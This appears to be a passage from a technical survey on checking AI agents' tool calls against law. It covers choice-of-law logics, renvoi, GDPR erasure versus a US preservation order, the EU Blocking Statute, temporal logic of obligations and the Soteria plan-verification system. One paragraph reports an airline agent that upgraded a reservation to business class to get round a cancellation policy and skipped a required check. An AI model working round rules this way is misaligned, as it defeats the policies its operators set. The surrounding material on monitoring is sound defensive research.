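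Filling gaps in the ranking automatically can be worse than leaving them open. Hatschka and colleagues place the duties that outrank nothing at level 2, remove them, place the duties that now outrank nothing at level 3, and continue upwards. Suppose a company's encoder ranks the tax law above the GDPR's duty to erase, and that duty above an internal policy of keeping old messages for staff training. The encoder doesn't know how the US court order compares with any of them and leaves it unranked. The training policy and the court order both outrank nothing, so both go to level 2. The duty to erase goes to level 3 and the tax law to level 4. When the agent proposes to delete messages that the court order covers, the checker will find that the duty to erase them prevails over the court order. Nobody at the company decided this, and it happens only because the encoder ranked the duty to erase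 above the training policy.

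## Rules from several legal systems

Any private dispute with links to more than one country raises a problem similar to that of ranking a US court order against EU law. Courts handle such disputes under private international law, also called conflict of laws, which mostly avoids ranking one country's law above another's.

States treat one another's legal systems as equals, as Markovich notes in *On the Formal Structure of Rules in Conflict of Laws* (2019), so no ranking between them exists before a case arises. The prevailing method for choosing between them goes back to the nineteenth-century jurist Savigny, who proposed looking for the legal system most closely connected to the case.

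### Choosing a court and a law

A court with an international case must first decide whether it has jurisdiction, meaning the authority to hear the case, and then which country's law applies, a question known as choice of law. A court in one country may have to apply another country's law. In the EU, the Brussels I Recast regulation governs jurisdiction and the Rome I regulation governs the applicable law (*Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, 2025). Language models seem to handle choice-of-law rules well, at least when the rule is clear. In the experiments of *Silicon Formalism* (2026), GPT followed the prescribed rule in every case.

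An ordinary norm in input/output logic pairs a situation with a duty, written $(a, x)$. Markovich writes a choice-of-law rule as $(A, N)$, where $A$ is a class of cases, such as inheritances, and $N$ is a whole legal system. For inheritances, the rule determines which country's law the court applies, but not who inherits.

### One module for each country

Dung and Sartor (2011), in *The Modular Logic of Private International Law*, turned this procedure into a program. They store each country's law in separate modules, and one module can call another with a question. The top module for an Italian court looks roughly like this:

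```
decision(Case, Court, Outcome) :-
  call(jurisdiction(italy) + Case, has_jurisdiction(italy)),
  call(competence(italy) + Case, has_competence(Court)),
  call(applicable_law(italy) + Case, applicable_law(Country)),
  call(substantive_law(Country) + Case, Outcome).
```

Their example concerns a British company, Jones, that supplies software to an Italian company, Rossi. Rossi fails to pay in full. The contract fixes compensation of 20,000 euros for that, but it doesn't name the law that governs it. Italian law would let a judge reduce an excessive sum, while English law, as the example presents it, enforces the sum in full. Jones sues in Bologna, and the program makes four calls:

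1. The jurisdiction module finds that Rossi, the defendant, has its domicile in Italy, so Italian courts may hear the case.
2. The competence module finds that the Bologna court covers that domicile.
3. The applicable-law module passes the question to a module for the Rome Convention, the predecessor of Rome I. The parties chose no law, so the convention points to the country with the closest connection. It presumes that this is the country of the party whose performance characterises the contract. Jones supplies the software from the United Kingdom, so `Country` becomes `uk`.
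4. The module for UK substantive law finds that Rossi must pay 20,000 euros.

The program never opens the module for Italian contract law. If a programmer had put both countries' rules in one set, the rules would imply both that the judge may reduce the sum and that the judge may not, and in classical logic any statement follows from a contradiction. Separate modules avoid this contradiction without anyone having to rank English law above Italian law.

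Conclusions inside a module are still defeasible. An argument can assume, for example, that no other country has a closer connection to the contract, and another argument can defeat it by proving that one does. Sometimes two arguments defeat each other. Courts disagreed for years about how easily a closer connection elsewhere should displace the convention's presumption. English judges displaced it readily, while a Dutch court in 1992 applied Dutch law to the sale of a paper press because the seller was Dutch, although all the sale's other connections were to France. Dung and Sartor give each doctrine its own module and have the program reason credulously, so that a lawyer preparing a case can see both possible outcomes.

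A gate that uses credulous answers should check whether an action is forbidden, so that one doctrine forbidding it is enough to stop the call or send it to a person. If the gate checks whether the action is permitted, the answer will be "yes" as soon as one doctrine permits it, even if others forbid it.

The sample code also contains a mistake in its jurisdiction clause. Italian law gives Italian courts jurisdiction over a defendant who takes part in the proceedings without objecting. The clause omits the requirement that the defendant take part and assumes there is no objection unless one is proved, so the program gives Italy jurisdiction even when it has no information about the defendant. Dung and Sartor describe their formalization as very rough, and the mistake is easy to correct. But in a working checker, it would send every foreign dispute with an incomplete file to the Italian modules.

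Calegari, Contissa and colleagues, in *Arg-tuProlog* (2020), built working software for the modular approach. They tested it on a case in which the defendant, Marius, lives in Rome. When his business is also in Rome, the program returns one court. When they move the business to Sofia, it returns both the Rome court, under Italian law, and the Sofia court, under Bulgarian law. They present this as an inconsistency detected by the software, but two courts can both have jurisdiction without contradiction, and the person suing then chooses between them.

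### When the foreign law sends the case back

Dung and Sartor left out *renvoi* (French for "sending back"). A foreign legal system includes its own choice-of-law rules, and renvoi occurs when these point to a third country's law or back to the first country's.

Markovich describes the real case of Sándor Farkas, a Hungarian who moved to France, became a French citizen and died there, leaving a house in Hungary. His siblings opened probate proceedings before a Hungarian notary. Hungarian rules selected the law of his nationality at death, which was French. For land and buildings, French rules selected the law of the place where they stand, which was Hungarian. Following every reference would have sent the notary back and forth between the two laws endlessly. The Hungarian statute prevented this by providing that a reference to foreign law means only the foreign rules that directly settle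 the matter, except that Hungarian law applies if the foreign law refers back to Hungary. The notary therefore used Hungarian inheritance law.

Baldoni, Giordano and Satoh, in *Renvoi in Private International Law* (2019), express such chains in a modal logic, where $[A]\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds in the law of country $A$. In simplified form, their referral rule is

$$[A]\,\textit{governs}(m, X) \leftarrow \textit{refers}(A, B, m) \land [B]\,\textit{governs}(m, X)$$

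If the rules of country $A$ refer a matter to country $B$, the law of $B$ determines which country's law governs it. Each referral adds a country to the path, which the program records. If a country appears on the path twice, a further rule ends the search and makes that country's law the governing one. For the path $A, B, C, D, B$, the law of $B$ governs.

This stopping rule gives an answer, but the referral rule can still fire again. The program can go on from the second $B$ to $C$, which is now also on the path twice, and then to $D$, so it would return three governing laws for one inheritance. Baldoni and colleagues acknowledge that their logic needs a way to cut off these spurious answers and leave it to later work. Their worked example also uses one set of jurisdiction rules for all countries, which makes loops less likely than they are in practice.

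The model of van Berkel, Markovich and colleagues, in *Arguing About Choosing a Normative System* (2023), handles the stopping point better. It combines input/output logic with formal argumentation, in which arguments attack one another and the program works out which of them survive. All countries share two conditions. Each has exactly one choice-of-law rule for any given case, and the search ends when it reaches a country whose rules it has already consulted. A country may also limit the number of referrals, with or without an exception for a referral that leads back to the court's own country. Hungary has a limit of one, with the exception. For the Farkas house, the model builds these arguments:

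1. Hungarian rules refer the case to France. That uses up the limit, so the notary has a licence to apply French inheritance law.
2. French rules refer the case back to Hungary. The exception allows this extra step, so the notary also has a licence to apply Hungarian inheritance law.
3. Because the case has come back, the licence to apply French law lapses.

Under the example's simplified rules, French law would give the house to the spouse and Hungarian law would give it to the siblings. Both arguments remain valid as statements about each country's law, but only the Hungarian one still has a licence, so the siblings inherit. Hungarian law prevails because the chain ended there. The model does not rank Hungary over France.

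A programmer can't replace these settings with one rule about loops. If French rules had pointed to Belgium, the Hungarian limit would stop the chain in France, but a program with only a loop rule would continue to Belgium. The policy also varies by subject. Dung and Sartor note that the Rome Convention excludes renvoi for contracts, whereas Italy's general statute accepts a reference to a third country only if that country does not refer the case onward.

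The result can also depend on where somebody sues, so parties go forum shopping, choosing the court whose rules lead to the law that favours them most. In another example from van Berkel and colleagues, three countries refer a case to one another in a circle. A duty holds wherever the claim starts if it is in all three countries' laws, but not if it is in only one.

This matters more to an agent than to a judge. A judge starts from a known court, but an agent acts before anyone has sued. Let $F$ be the set of countries whose courts might plausibly hear a dispute about a call $c$, and let $law(f)$ be the law that the rules of country $f$ would select. A cautious check would pass the call only if

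$$\forall f \in F:\ \neg\textit{Forbidden}_{law(f)}(c)$$

Such a check blocks more calls than any single court would rule against. It also relies on someone listing the right courts. If they leave one out, the check can wrongly allow a call, and no later step in the logic will catch the error.

### Rules that cross the border

Separate modules work as long as the judge needs only the law that the choice-of-law rules select. Rotolo and Sartor (2024), in *Logical Models for Private International Law*, argue that this law alone is often not enough. Sartor had himself helped to design the modular model. Some domestic rules are mandatory whatever law governs the case. Under the public policy exception, a court refuses to apply foreign law whose effects would violate fundamental principles at home. Many US states use interest analysis, a method that treats some conflicts between states' laws as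 real. Rotolo and Sartor also imagine an Italian judge who has to apply US contract law to a public body, where the Italian constitution might protect the official who acted for that body in good faith. A contract clause choosing US law is hardly a reason for the judge to ignore the constitution. Rotolo and Sartor conclude that defeasible reasoning, with some ranking of rules, is still necessary.

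*Computing Private International Law* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2021) extends defeasible logic in two ways to handle rules from several legal systems. First, it labels each statement and rule with a legal system, so a rule of one system can use a fact about another as a premise. Second, it adds meta-rules, whose conclusions are rules. A meta-rule can import a US liability rule into Italian proceedings when the parties have chosen US law, and the priority relation can let a mandatory Italian rule defeat the imported one. Governatori and colleagues show that the running time grows at most with the square of the size of the rules.

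The labels fit Article 17(3)(b) of the GDPR well, since that exception depends on which legal system requires the company to keep the data. If the company has its seat in Germany, one can write

$$\textit{MustKeep}^{\text{DE}} \Rightarrow_{\text{EU}} \neg\textit{MustErase}^{\text{EU}}$$

This is a rule of EU law with a premise about German law. An American duty to keep the data, $\textit{MustKeep}^{\text{US}}$, does not match the premise, so the European duty to erase the data still applies. A program without labels would probably represent the German and American duties to keep data as a single variable such as `must_keep`, and a US court order would then mistakenly cancel the right to erasure.

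A court that applies foreign law must also decide how to interpret it. Governatori and colleagues discuss a case in which a mother from Cameroon asked an Italian court to declare an Italian man the father of her daughter. Cameroonian law applied, and it required her to sue within two years after the man stopped living with her or stopped contributing to the child's *entretien*, or support. The meaning of that word affects when the two years begin. Rotolo and Sartor work through one possible encoding, in which a literal reading in Cameroon accepts even irregular support, while an argument from the Italian constitution favours regular support. A meta-rule imports the Italian reading, and a priority ranks it above the Cameroonian one. They present this only as an arguable position, so the program's answer is only as well justified as the priority someone entered.

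### Two courts that each claim the last word

The choice-of-law models assume that one court has the case and knows whose rules to start from. Steen tested *rio*, the program for input/output logic from the previous section, on a dispute in which two courts disagreed about this. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had asked the European Court of Justice to interpret EU treaty law for a case about a European Central Bank bond-buying programme. The European court found that the programme did not conflict with the treaties, but in May 2020 the German court refused to follow that ruling. It held that the European court had made a serious error of method by not assessing adequacy, and had therefore acted outside its powers.

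German courts must normally follow such rulings, but not those that exceed the European court's powers. The German court faulted the European court for not assessing adequacy. But the treaties allow the European court only to interpret law in these proceedings. On a standard reading, that rules out assessing adequacy, which arguably counts as applying the law to a case.

Steen encoded the facts and nine norms, and ran the program under several settings:

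- Without constraints, the norms produce a contradiction.
- With constraints but no preferences, there are three maximal consistent sets of norms, one matching the European court's position and two matching the German court's. The output common to all three includes no duty to follow the ruling and no duty to reject it. It says only that the German court must follow the ruling if the ruling is methodically sound.
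- If the user prefers the German court's norms on method, the German court must not follow the ruling.
- If the user prefers the European court's norms on method, the German court must follow it.

Adding *lex specialis* gives the rule about exceeding powers priority over the general duty to follow rulings. This still does not settle the dispute, because the only new conclusion is that the German court must not follow an unsound ruling.

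The program did not resolve the conflict, and Steen says openly that the preferences come from outside. The program is still useful to a lawyer because it separated the disputed point from what both positions share, such as the European court's duty to assess proportionality. In an automatic gate, however, the preference file would contain the whole legal decision, and anyone who edited it would be taking sides between two supreme courts.

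### Laws that apply at the same time

Choice of law has a narrower purpose than a pre-action check. It selects a single law for a court to apply to a private dispute, and it does not release anyone from the tax, privacy or criminal laws of other states. A company in Germany cannot escape the GDPR by choosing New York law in its contracts. Even in a contract case, the selected law may not be the only one that applies. Dung and Sartor mention an Italian consumer who buys a service from a US company under US law but keeps the protection of Italian consumer rules.

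Many laws usually apply to a company's AI agent at once. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) matched common types of agent with the EU laws that their actions trigger. An ordinary customer-service agent, which reads order histories and issues refunds, falls under the GDPR and the transparency duties of the EU AI Act. On an online platform it also falls under the Digital Services Act, and if it feeds into credit or insurance decisions, it may count as high-risk under the AI Act. No rule selects one of these laws to apply alone, so a checker built from modules has to query every relevant module and combine the answers. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a provider's basic task is to make a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects.

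Often the company can comply with all the rules by following the strictest one on each point. *SCITUS* (2026), a framework for organisations in Canada, recommends satisfying every requirement that might apply instead of working out the legal minimum. It finds that Canadian AI requirements mostly add to one another and rarely conflict, and that meeting all of them costs less than the legal analysis needed to avoid some. The same strategy works when one state forbids what another merely permits. In 2000 a French court ordered Yahoo to block access to auctions of Nazi memorabilia that were legal in the United States. Yahoo could obey without breaking US law, which did not require it to show the auctions to people in France. The strategy fails only when one state requires what another forbids.

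### The preservation order

That happened to OpenAI in 2025, in a lawsuit brought by *The New York Times* and other plaintiffs. On 13 May, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days. According to a law firm's summary, Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, the order expressly included data that users had asked to delete and data subject to statutory rights of erasure. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) raises the question of whether the order violated the GDPR but does not answer it directly. It says that OpenAI was complying because it had to follow the law, and that the demand did not match the company's privacy standards.

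The company in the running example faces the same problem on a smaller scale with its customer's record. If one of the grounds in Article 17 applies, the position differs from one part of the record to another:

| Part of the record | EU and member-state law | US order | Lawful course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile, if outside the order | Erase | No duty | Erase |
| Invoices | Keep, under tax law | Keep, if covered | Keep |
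| Covered messages necessary for legal claims | No duty to erase | Keep | Keep |
| Other covered messages | Erase | Keep | None |

The hard part is drawing the boundary between the last two rows, which depends on the exception for legal claims in Article 17(3)(e) of the GDPR. The wording does not restrict the exception to claims in European courts or to the company's own claims, so evidence for a US lawsuit can plausibly qualify. It would be absurd for the GDPR to force a company to destroy messages it needed for its defence.

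However, the word "necessary" limits the exemption, and a broad preservation order covers data before anyone has established which of them matter. According to Duane Morris, the New York court reasoned that even transient data can be critical to issues such as bias and representativeness. This supports keeping a large sample, but perhaps not every message from every European customer. OpenAI had also called the plaintiffs' demand "sweeping and unnecessary", which would have made it awkward to tell a European regulator that keeping all the data was necessary. Article 17(3)(e) therefore probably covers only part of what such an order requires.

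Whether or not the exemption covers a given message, deleting it would violate the US order, so the gate should not pass `delete_record` as allowed. But the checker cannot derive that keeping the message is lawful. The labelled logic can hold both $\textit{MustKeep}^{\text{US}}$ and $\textit{MustErase}^{\text{EU}}$ without contradiction, because they are statements about different legal systems. The company, however, cannot both keep and erase the same message on the same server. Since the logic does not reveal this conflict by itself, the programmer has to add a test that compares duties across labels and reports when they conflict.

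The rule can change quickly. OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025. After a negotiated change to the order, OpenAI still had to store some data from April to September, but it no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. The order had never covered ChatGPT Enterprise customers. A checker would have needed the date, the product and the origin of each conversation to apply the order correctly. A checker still using the May version in November would have blocked deletions that European law required and no US order still prevented.

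### A law against obeying another law

The EU's Blocking Statute, Regulation 2271/96, conflicts with US law deliberately, whereas the conflict between the preservation order and the GDPR was accidental. The EU adopted the statute in 1996 in response to US sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya that also restricted trade between those countries and companies outside the United States, as *Interpreting an unsatisfactory EU Blocking Statute* explains. Article 5 forbids people and companies in the EU to comply with the foreign laws listed in the statute's annex, according to the law firm Elvinger Hoss' *Foreign sanctions* (2022).

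Bank Melli Iran's Hamburg branch depended on telecommunication contracts with Telekom Deutschland. The US Treasury put the bank on its sanctions list, and US secondary sanctions then barred even non-US companies from doing business with it, as Linklaters' *The CJEU rules on the interpretation of Article 5* recounts. Telekom gave notice to end the contracts. The bank sued, arguing that the notices violated Article 5 and were therefore void under German law. A Hamburg appeal court referred the matter to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in December 2021 in *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland GmbH*.

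The judges held that a company may end such a contract without giving reasons. But if the evidence suggests at first sight that the company was complying with the US sanctions, it must prove it had another motive. The bank could rely on the statute in an ordinary civil case to have the termination annulled, as Agence Europe's *EU blocking statute can be invoked in civil proceedings* reported. One condition is that annulment must not affect the company disproportionately, so the national court has to weigh the statute's aims against the likelihood and size of the company's losses.

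The second paragraph of Article 5 of the statute also allows a company to apply to the European Commission for authorisation to comply with the foreign law if refusing would seriously damage its interests or those of the EU. The Court treated a failure to apply as relevant when weighing proportionality. Lupicinio's *Judgment of the Court of Justice on Case C-124/20* reports that the Hamburg court doubted the procedure offers much protection, because it considered that the Commission grants authorisation restrictively and that the risk of economic loss alone is not enough.

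Suppose an agent at an EU telecoms company proposes to call `terminate_contract` for a customer on the US sanctions list. With labels for the two systems, the rules are roughly

$$\textit{ToComply} \Rightarrow_{\text{EU}} \neg\textit{Terminate}^{\text{EU}} \qquad \textit{Sanctioned} \Rightarrow_{\text{US}} \textit{Terminate}^{\text{US}} \qquad \textit{Authorised} \leadsto \textit{Terminate}^{\text{EU}}$$

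*ToComply* means that the company is ending the contract to obey the US sanctions. The last rule is a defeater, which blocks the EU prohibition once the Commission has granted authorisation. A program can look up whether the customer is on the US list, whether the annex names the US law, and whether the company has an authorisation. If the company has one, the rules no longer conflict and the check can pass the termination under both sets. Otherwise, the program can report that the call may breach EU law and that keeping the contract may expose the company to US sanctions. It can also tell staff to consider applying for authorisation before anyone acts.

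Neither the EU nor the US legal system can set a priority between their rules that binds the other. Each would put its own rules first, as the two courts did in Steen's case study. The checker also cannot calculate whether annulment would be proportionate or whether the Commission will agree to an application. It can only report a separate verdict for each legal system, leaving people to decide which violation would do less harm.

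The condition *ToComply* is also hard to check because it depends on the company's motive. A call to `terminate_contract` may be lawful if the reason is that the customer stopped paying, but unlawful with identical arguments if the reason is the sanctions. The agent's own explanation is weak evidence of the company's motive, and the company's software may be stronger evidence. If its gate contains a rule that ends service for every customer on the US sanctions list, that rule is a written record of a policy of complying with US law, and a customer who sues could use it to shift the burden of proof onto the company.

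## Checking a whole plan

Suppose the company replaces `delete_record` with more selective tools, so that its agent can erase a customer's profile and messages but keep the invoices. Company policy also requires an email to the customer once the erasure is complete. The agent proposes `erase_profile`. The customer has passed the identity check and no rule protects the profile, so the gate allows the call. But the profile contained the customer's email address, so the agent can no longer send the required confirmation, even though every call complied with the rules.

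A series of calls that each look acceptable can also get around a rule. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline agent that was asked to cancel two reservations. The policy allows cancellation only in certain cases, such as when the ticket is business class. The agent upgraded one reservation to business class and then cancelled it, which the paper regards as a workaround that the policy does not permit. The agent also skipped a required check that no flight on the reservation had already been flown. A gate that examines one call at a time could catch the skipped check but would probably allow the upgrade.

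### Duties over time

Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Van Beest (2020), in *Business Process Full Compliance with Respect to a Set of Conditional Obligation*, describe a duty by its trigger $t$, its requirement $r$ and its deadline $d$. Each run of a process produces a trace, a sequence of states that record what is true after each step. An achievement obligation demands $r$ in at least one state between the trigger and the deadline. A maintenance obligation demands $r$ in every state of that period. If $\sigma_t$, $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_d$ are states in which the trigger, requirement and deadline occur, a trace complies when

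$$\text{achievement:}\quad \forall \sigma_t\, \exists \sigma_r:\ \sigma_t \preceq \sigma_r \land \neg\exists \sigma_d\,(\sigma_t \preceq \sigma_d \prec \sigma_r)$$

$$\text{maintenance:}\quad \forall \sigma_t\, \exists \sigma_d:\ \sigma_t \preceq \sigma_d \land \forall \sigma\,(\sigma_t \preceq \sigma \preceq \sigma_d \to r \in \sigma)$$

where $\prec$ means "earlier than". Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Kelsen, in *Business Process Regulatory Compliance is Hard*, give everyday examples. A restaurant customer has to pay the bill at some point before leaving, while someone reading secure data needs valid credentials the whole time. For the company, answering the customer within a month is an achievement obligation and keeping an invoice for its retention period is a maintenance obligation. The identity policy is a duty about order, because every deletion needs an earlier successful check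 on the same customer.

A gate can enforce duties about order, and many maintenance obligations, by blocking the call that would break them. Achievement obligations, such as the duty to erase, are harder to enforce because inaction breaks them. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a security team whose agent must resolve or escalate an incident ticket before finishing. The ticket may still be open at the end even if every call the agent makes is acceptable. A plan check can find this problem in advance by looking for a path that ends with the ticket open.

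The definitions above can give wrong results in two cases. Colombo Tosatto and colleagues assume that every deadline falls no later than the end of the process, so that a checker can always reach a verdict. But a support agent's plan may take two minutes, while the GDPR allows a month to reply, so the checker would reject a plan that properly leaves the reply for a colleague to send the next day. One event can also satisfy several triggers. If the requirement is just `confirmed`, a single email would discharge the duty to two customers, so an encoder needs a separate requirement for each.

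### The dispute over temporal logic

Engineers often write requirements like these in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to propositional logic. $\mathsf{G}\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds now and at every later step, and $\mathsf{F}\varphi$ means that it holds now or at some later step. The rule about tickets becomes $\mathsf{G}(\textit{open} \to \mathsf{F}\,\textit{closed})$.

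Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argues that LTL may be unsuitable for legal norms. The argument rests on a fictional privacy act with three sections:

- Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
- Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence.
- Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

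Governatori asked about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges, about an organisation that collects personal and medical information at the same time without a court order, then destroys the personal information unread. They all agreed that collecting the medical information was illegal. Destroying the personal information excuses the organisation for collecting it, but doesn't mean the organisation had permission to collect it. Without that permission, it had no right to collect the medical information either.

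Let $C$ stand for a court order, $A$ for collecting personal information, $B$ for destroying it and $D$ for collecting medical information. Governatori translates the act as

$$\neg C \to (\neg A \otimes B) \qquad C \to \mathsf{F}A \qquad \mathsf{G}\neg A \to \mathsf{G}\neg D \qquad \mathsf{F}A \to \mathsf{F}D$$

Here $\neg A \otimes B$ means that either $A$ never happens, or it happens and $B$ makes up for it. The translation uses $\mathsf{F}$ for permission because, if $\mathsf{G}\neg A$ expresses a prohibition on $A$, the absence of that prohibition is $\mathsf{F}A$.

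The organisation's conduct satisfies all four formulas. It destroyed the personal information, so the formula with $\otimes$ holds. There was no court order, so $C \to \mathsf{F}A$ requires nothing. The prohibition on medical information applies only if $A$ never happens, and $A$ did happen. The last formula holds because both $A$ and $D$ happened. A checker using this translation would therefore accept the illegal collection of medical information, as if the illegal collection of personal information had given permission for it.

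Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the translation is at fault, because "permitted" does not mean "will eventually happen". They write a formula that is true of exactly the runs that violate the act:

$$\mathsf{F}\big(\neg C \land (D \lor (A \land \neg\mathsf{F}B))\big)$$

A run violates the act if somebody, without a court order, collects medical information or collects personal information that nobody later destroys. The formula classifies the organisation correctly. Two further formulas identify the runs that comply fully and those that comply only because somebody made up for a breach.

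Alechina and colleagues are right that LTL can express the example, and Governatori had already conceded that the paradox defeats only one translation. Governatori's stronger objection is that a person has to work out which runs are illegal before writing such formulas. The formula above contains no permissions. Writing it required noticing that only a court order could permit the collection of personal information, and making the rule on medical information depend on $C$ directly. If the legislature later allowed collection with the person's consent, somebody would have to trace the effect on medical information and rewrite the formulas. In a logic with explicit permissions and defeasible rules, adding one permission would be enough. A checker could use such a logic to work out which duties are in force, then use temporal logic to test whether a plan meets them.

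LTL also doesn't measure elapsed time, so $\mathsf{F}B$ would hold even if destruction happened ten years later. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) uses metric first-order temporal logic, which adds time limits and can refer to data such as a customer number. The paper tests policies written in this logic by replaying recorded agent behaviour through an existing monitor.

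### Easy and hard versions of the problem

A single trace is easy to check. The algorithm of Colombo Tosatto and colleagues goes through it once with a list of the duties currently in force, so the time grows roughly with the number of steps times the number of duties. Plans are harder to check because they can branch and some of their steps may run in any order. Ten yes-or-no choices in a row allow 1,024 paths, and ten steps that can run in any order allow more than three million.

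A plan is fully compliant if every trace obeys every duty, and partially compliant if at least one trace does. How hard a plan is to check depends on which kind of compliance is being checked and how complicated the duties are. The results below are for plans that have no loops and whose branches are properly nested.

| Question | Duties | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Does one given trace comply? | Any combination of facts | Polynomial |
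| Does every trace comply? | Single facts only | Polynomial |
| Does every trace comply? | Any combination of facts | coNP-complete |
| Does at least one trace comply? | Any combination of facts | NP-complete |

For the NP-complete and coNP-complete problems, every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

Full compliance can be easy to check because the checker can take the duties one at a time and look for a trace that breaks each. If a duty mentions only single facts, such as "identity verified", whether a trace breaks it depends on the position of a few steps. The method of Colombo Tosatto and colleagues finds such violations by working up from individual steps through the nested blocks of the plan. This shortcut fails when duties can combine facts freely. Suppose each of $n$ choices makes one fact true or false, and a duty requires an arbitrary logical formula over those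 facts to hold at the end. Checking full compliance then means deciding whether the formula is true for all $2^n$ combinations of values, which is a coNP-complete problem.

Partial compliance is hard for a different reason. A single trace has to satisfy all the duties, so the checker cannot treat them separately. The proof in *Business Process Regulatory Compliance is Hard* starts from the problem of finding a route along one-way roads that visits every city on a map exactly once. Each city becomes a step, and the steps may run in any order. If no road leads from one city to another, a duty forbids taking the second city's step directly after the first's. The compliant orders are then exactly the routes that visit every city once, and deciding whether such a route exists is known to be NP-complete.

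A pre-action check mostly needs full compliance, since nobody knows in advance which branch the agent will take. After a plan fails, it is harder to determine whether the rules leave any way to do the task. In practice, many plans are small enough to check by brute force, as Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and colleagues note in *Efficient Full Compliance Checking of Concurrent Components for Business Process Models*. Loops are a separate problem because they can produce infinitely many traces. Nikolaou and colleagues model a loop as a free choice each round between repeating and leaving. With this model, the check can still find any violation, but it also blocks some safe plans.

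### Proving a plan in Soteria

Soteria, a system by He and colleagues, has a language model write a plan in a small programming language, then tries to prove that the plan is compliant before any tool runs. The plan is a guarded transition system, a graph whose nodes are stages of the task and whose edges are transitions between them. Each transition has at most one action, such as a tool call. A guard is a condition that must hold for the agent to take a transition, such as "the booking is at most 24 hours old".

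Each tool has a contract. Its precondition states what must be true of the inputs, and its postcondition states what the tool guarantees about the result. A payment tool might require a positive amount and guarantee a confirmation number. Separate policy specifications restrict sequences of calls. For example, the rule that the agent must check for flown flights before cancelling is

$$\forall c:\textit{Cancel}\ \ \exists c':\textit{NoFlown}.\ \ c' \prec c \,\land\, c'.\textit{id} = c.\textit{id} \,\land\, c'.\textit{result} = \textit{true}$$

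Every cancellation needs an earlier check on the same reservation, and that check must have confirmed that no flight had been flown.

Soteria passes the plan to Dafny, a program that tries to prove statements about code for all possible inputs. Let $\Sigma(s)$ be everything known about the plan's variables at stage $s$. Dafny has to establish three properties:

- **Tool contracts:** every call meets its tool's precondition. For a call to tool $a$ with arguments $v$ behind guard $g$, this means $\Sigma(s) \land g \Rightarrow P_a(v)$.
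- **Progress:** the plan can't get stuck. Every stage that is not an end point must be reachable, and at least one of its guards must always be true, so $\Sigma(s) \Rightarrow g_1 \lor \dots \lor g_n$.
- **Policy compliance:** every path to an end point satisfies every policy specification.

He and colleagues illustrate this with a flawed plan for cancelling a reservation. The plan looks up the reservation, calculates the hours since booking, and cancels if the number is 24 or less; otherwise it declines. It passes the progress test because every number of hours leads to one of these two outcomes. To test the policy, Soteria adds a log to the plan. The log exists only for the proof and records every relevant call. On the path to a successful cancellation, it contains one cancellation and no check for flown flights. The formula is false there, so Dafny reports an error and Soteria rejects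 the plan.

The language model receives a message that identifies the failed rule and tries again, up to eight times. The new plan has to add the missing check and cancel only if it shows that no flight has been flown, because the formula requires a positive result as well as the check itself.

Long plans give the model more chances to make mistakes, so Soteria keeps a library of verified sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancellations and refunds. A larger plan can use a sub-plan like a tool, relying only on its contract. In the airline tests, the model produced a fully verified plan in 65 of 68 planning turns with this library and in 38 of 60 without it.

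### Monitoring during execution

The agent may depart from a verified plan, and Soteria continues with a partly verified one if the model runs out of attempts. A monitor therefore checks each proposed call and blocks it if that call, together with the earlier ones, would violate a specification. The agent can then consult the plan for another way forward. By default, the agent may also make harmless calls outside the plan, such as looking up a second reservation, but a strict mode allows only the steps in the plan.

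The monitor works with the actual values that tools return, while the proof has to cover every value they might return. But the monitor tests achievement obligations only when the task ends. For example, some of the specifications require an agent that writes a file to read it back afterwards. If the agent never does, the monitor can report the omission, but there is no call for it to block. The proof can reject the plan for omitting this step before the agent writes anything.

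Checking a plan in advance also avoids wasted work. Nikolaou and colleagues consider an agent that must analyse a security alert and then isolate the affected computer, a step that requires approval. If the plan contains no step for getting approval, a check on each call detects the gap only after the agent has finished the analysis. Their system finds the gap in the plan and returns the failing path to the model for repair. Dantas and colleagues found that existing runtime monitors provide guarantees only for single steps or short horizons, and they rank enforcement over whole plans among the most important open problems.

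### Results

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks: 50 for an airline, 114 for a retailer and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks involving files and other tools. They compared it with agents given only written instructions, a language model that judged each call, and two rule-based monitors. With Soteria, none of the four models committed a violation in any run. The best result from any other method was 93 percent of runs without a violation.

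The table gives the percentage of tasks that agents completed with no violation, first for the best alternative and then for Soteria.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0 → 60.0 | 20.2 → 35.1 | 2.3 → 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0 → 62.0 | 38.6 → 45.6 | 2.3 → 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 → 70.0 | 31.6 → 56.1 | 4.7 → 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0 → 88.0 | 46.5 → 90.4 | 11.6 → 18.6 |

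Averaged over the twelve combinations, Soteria's success rate is about 1.7 times that of the best alternative.

The perfect compliance score is less impressive than it sounds, because He and colleagues counted violations using the same specifications that the monitor enforces. They also corrected some specifications and added missing ones while auditing the results. The success rates are more informative, because a system that blocked every call would comply perfectly but have a success rate of zero.

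Soteria's results need some caution. On Toolathlon, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2 percent of tasks without any guardrail, if violations are ignored, and 18.6 percent with Soteria, so the added safety reduced the amount of completed work there. The main results also come from a single attempt at each task. In five repeats of the airline test with GPT-5.4-mini, limited to three planning retries to save money, Soteria's average success rate was 50.8 percent, against 48.0 percent for AgentSpec, one of the rule-based monitors, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

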